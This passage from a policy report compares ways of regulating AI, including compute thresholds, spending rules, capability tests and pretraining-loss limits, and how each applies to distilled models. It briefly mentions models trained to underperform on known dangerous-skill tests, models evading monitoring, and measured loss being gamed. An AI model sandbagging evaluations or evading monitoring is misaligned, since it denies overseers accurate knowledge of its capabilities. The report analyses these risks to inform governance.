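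Ord also considers counting run-time computation, but sees a more basic problem with doing so. Current thresholds regulate a model as a dangerous object. If the total depended on how people run the model, the same parameters would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and the developer couldn't know in advance which side a customer's use would fall on.

Hooker would prefer a threshold that moves automatically to one fixed in law, and would combine compute with other measures of risk. The threshold could, for example, cover a set share of models, starting with those trained on the most compute. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable and still cover the newest leading models. But the threshold would rise as the largest models grow, while the compute needed for any given capability falls. A small model that matched last year's leader would therefore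 be further below the threshold every year.

### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower line for large companies in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026. A developer would take on duties only if it met both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

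Such developers would have to test their models for risks involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and regularly hire an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. According to the framework, the compute needed to build a dangerous model may fall, and a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

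The risk reports are important for distilled models because they would have to cover every model a company offers to the public, along with any much riskier ones it uses internally. Developers would publish them at least every six months. A small student model sold by a large company would therefore appear in the report even though its training compute is far below 10^25 FLOP. California's law doesn't require a company to publish anything comparable about the student.

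In October, Anthropic gave lawmakers a confidential draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in the framework. Under these proposals, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

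David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill almost at once. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepts that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argues that the bill as written will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He said that rules meant for those models would raise costs for smaller firms and independent developers, giving richer competitors an advantage.

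Sacks would be right if the only condition were a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a startup can train a model that large for about $14 million, and the price of computation keeps falling. But the framework exempts any company below both of its financial limits, and a company with $500 million in AI revenue isn't small. His objection is much weaker if the bill keeps this financial condition, but serious if the bill drops it or covers developers that meet either the compute condition or the financial one.

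The hundredfold gap is also less informative than it seems. Even if Sacks is right about the largest models, a threshold of 10^27, or even 10^26, would have missed some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier.

The proposal is weakest against small developers with capable models, because they meet neither of its conditions. VibeThinker-3B is too small to reach 10^25 FLOP with any realistic amount of training text, so the rule doesn't cover it, whatever its developer earns. The rule also doesn't cover anyone who tunes a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars. In the second half of its framework, Anthropic partly addresses this gap by asking governments to prepare for biological and cyber attacks wherever the capability comes from.

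### Regulating developers instead of models

Epoch AI suggests going further and regulating AI organizations rather than individual models, which would avoid many arguments about what to count. A rule could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI and cover everything it builds. California's November review points partly in this direction.

American proposals have combined company size with a model test. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes a US House of Representatives draft that sets two levels. A company that has trained a frontier model counts as a frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year, and as a large frontier developer if they had more than $500 million. The $50 million threshold would cover many more companies than California's heavier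 duties do, but only those that have trained a frontier model.

A rule based purely on spending would cover a company that put its compute into an unreleased teacher model and sold a smaller model trained from it, because both models belong to the company. The rule would also cover a large developer that keeps every training run below 10^26 FLOP.

The strongest objection is that money measures what a company can afford, and a model can be useful to an attacker however rich its developer is. If someone can add a dangerous skill as cheaply as Muennighoff and colleagues improved s1's mathematics, a spending rule wouldn't cover it. The rule would also apply to rich companies that build only harmless models, unless it exempted them after a quick review. Companies could try to stay below the limit by arguing about which income comes from AI, or by moving research into a separate business, which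 is why the existing laws count affiliates.

Spending rules are therefore best suited to sparing small developers, and they do this better than compute thresholds because they measure ability to pay directly. They do not slow the spread of a capability beyond large companies.

### Testing what models can do

If dangerous capabilities are the concern, the obvious alternative to compute thresholds is to test for those capabilities. A test would treat a distilled model, a reasoning model and a large untuned model alike if they could all carry out the same attack, regardless of how they gained that ability.

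*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives several reasons not to rely on tests alone:

- Capabilities are hard to measure, and a test that fails to find one doesn't prove that it isn't there.
- Researchers have no standard tests, so two competent teams can reach different conclusions.
- Outsiders need much more access to check a test result than to check a compute total.
- Developers can train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous skills.
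- Thorough testing is expensive, and a developer can't know before training whether its model will be covered.

The evidence on small models shows two problems with using a legal test of what a model can do. The test could reasonably copy either Meta's short practice break-ins or AISI's long simulated attack, and a model might pass one and fail the other. Later tuning can also make the result out of date, which is a particular problem with open-weight models, which anyone can tune.

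The cost argument is weaker than it was. By AISI's figures, even a long attack run costs less than $100. Designing the tests and interpreting the results cost much more, but a government can spread that expense over many models. It can also test open-weight models without their developers' help, as AISI and CAISI have done. But without that help, it can test them only after release, when nobody can take the parameters back.

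Missing institutions may be a bigger obstacle than money. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a regulatory framework that OpenAI proposed shortly before Anthropic proposed its own. It found that OpenAI described how federal law should override state law in far more detail than it described measurement methods, threshold definitions or the organizations that would do the assessments. Most of what the system needs doesn't exist yet. Anthropic acknowledges the same shortage of evaluators and asks governments to set standards and help pay for new evaluators.

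The hardest objection to replacing compute thresholds with tests is that somebody has to decide which models to test. Requiring thorough tests of every model would burden thousands of developers, most of them harmless, but regulators couldn't limit the requirement to dangerous models without knowing the results in advance. An easy-to-apply first filter is therefore unavoidable, and compute is one of the few candidates. That is why the law-journal article treats compute and tests as complements, and why the AI Act lets the Commission designate models below its threshold. For small models, the filter could be a quick automated test, followed by thorough testing of those that do unexpectedly well. Quick tests are the easiest to cheat on, so this would work best for developers who aren't trying to hide anything.

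### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's Pachocki proposed a different measure in November 2026. Developers would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until researchers could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. This is a way to slow all frontier development, whereas a compute threshold selects models for scrutiny.

A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on compute because it adjusts automatically when developers find better pretraining methods. These methods can make a model more capable with the same number of operations, but they also lower its loss. A METR commenter quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better basis than compute for this reason, though not necessarily the right basis.

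Anthropic's Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 lists in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

First, loss doesn't reflect capability gained through reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. If Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models also applied to closed ones, a cap on loss could slow progress by at most about half.

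The second problem is that developers can easily raise a model's measured loss without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model can be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, its measured loss is infinite. In a subtler version, the model might give one token in a thousand a probability of one in a trillion. Each of those tokens contributes −ln(10^−12) ≈ 27.6, which adds about 0.027 to the average loss. That is almost the whole difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. An auditor would need to read the training code and data to find the trick, and perhaps retrain the model to see what it can really do.

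Kaplan's third drawback is that if only pretraining has a limit, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI thinks faulty training may also have contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Lorica adds, from the same reply, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

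On that last problem, Larsen and colleagues add that methods developers discover but can't use would pile up, and progress could jump if someone broke the limit or if thieves passed the methods to a competitor. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They still support Pachocki's proposal, because they think even a temporary delay is worthwhile and an agreed standard could improve over time. Kaplan would track not only loss but also how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

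A loss limit set for the frontier won't help much with small distilled models, because it will almost never restrict them. Tuning on a teacher's answers happens after pretraining, so it doesn't change the base model's loss. A student that learns from a teacher throughout pretraining reaches a given loss with less text, but its size still limits how low its loss can go. The limit might delay the next teacher, which would indirectly slow the development of its students.

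### The remedies compared

The table includes the present thresholds for comparison. "Before training" means that a developer can tell in advance whether the rule will apply.

| Rule | Does it catch a distilled model? | Can it apply before training? | How easily can developers game it? | Whom does it burden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present thresholds | Rarely, because they leave out the teacher's training | Yes | With some effort, by moving compute into whatever is exempt | Developers of the largest models |
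| Count the teacher's compute | Yes, if the teacher is above the line and its compute is known | Only if the developer knows the teacher's total | Easily, by hiding where the data came from | Anyone who trains on a large model's answers, including small firms |
| Lower line for models trained to reason | Some, such as DeepSeek's 32B student, but few of the smallest | Yes, once the developer has planned its post-training | With some effort, by disputing what counts as reasoning training | Many mid-sized developers |
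| 10^25 FLOP, for large developers only | Yes in a large developer's risk reports; otherwise no | Yes | With some effort, through accounting for compute or revenue | Companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending |
| Revenue or spending alone | Yes if a large company makes it; otherwise no | Yes | With some effort, by splitting up companies or reclassifying income | Large companies, including those with harmless models |
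| Capability tests | Yes, if someone tests it | No | Easily for known tests, less so for varied ones run by outsiders | Every developer that has to test, or the government if it does the testing |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Almost never | Partly, since developers can forecast loss and measure it during training | Easily, unless auditors can inspect the code and data | Frontier developers that agree to it |
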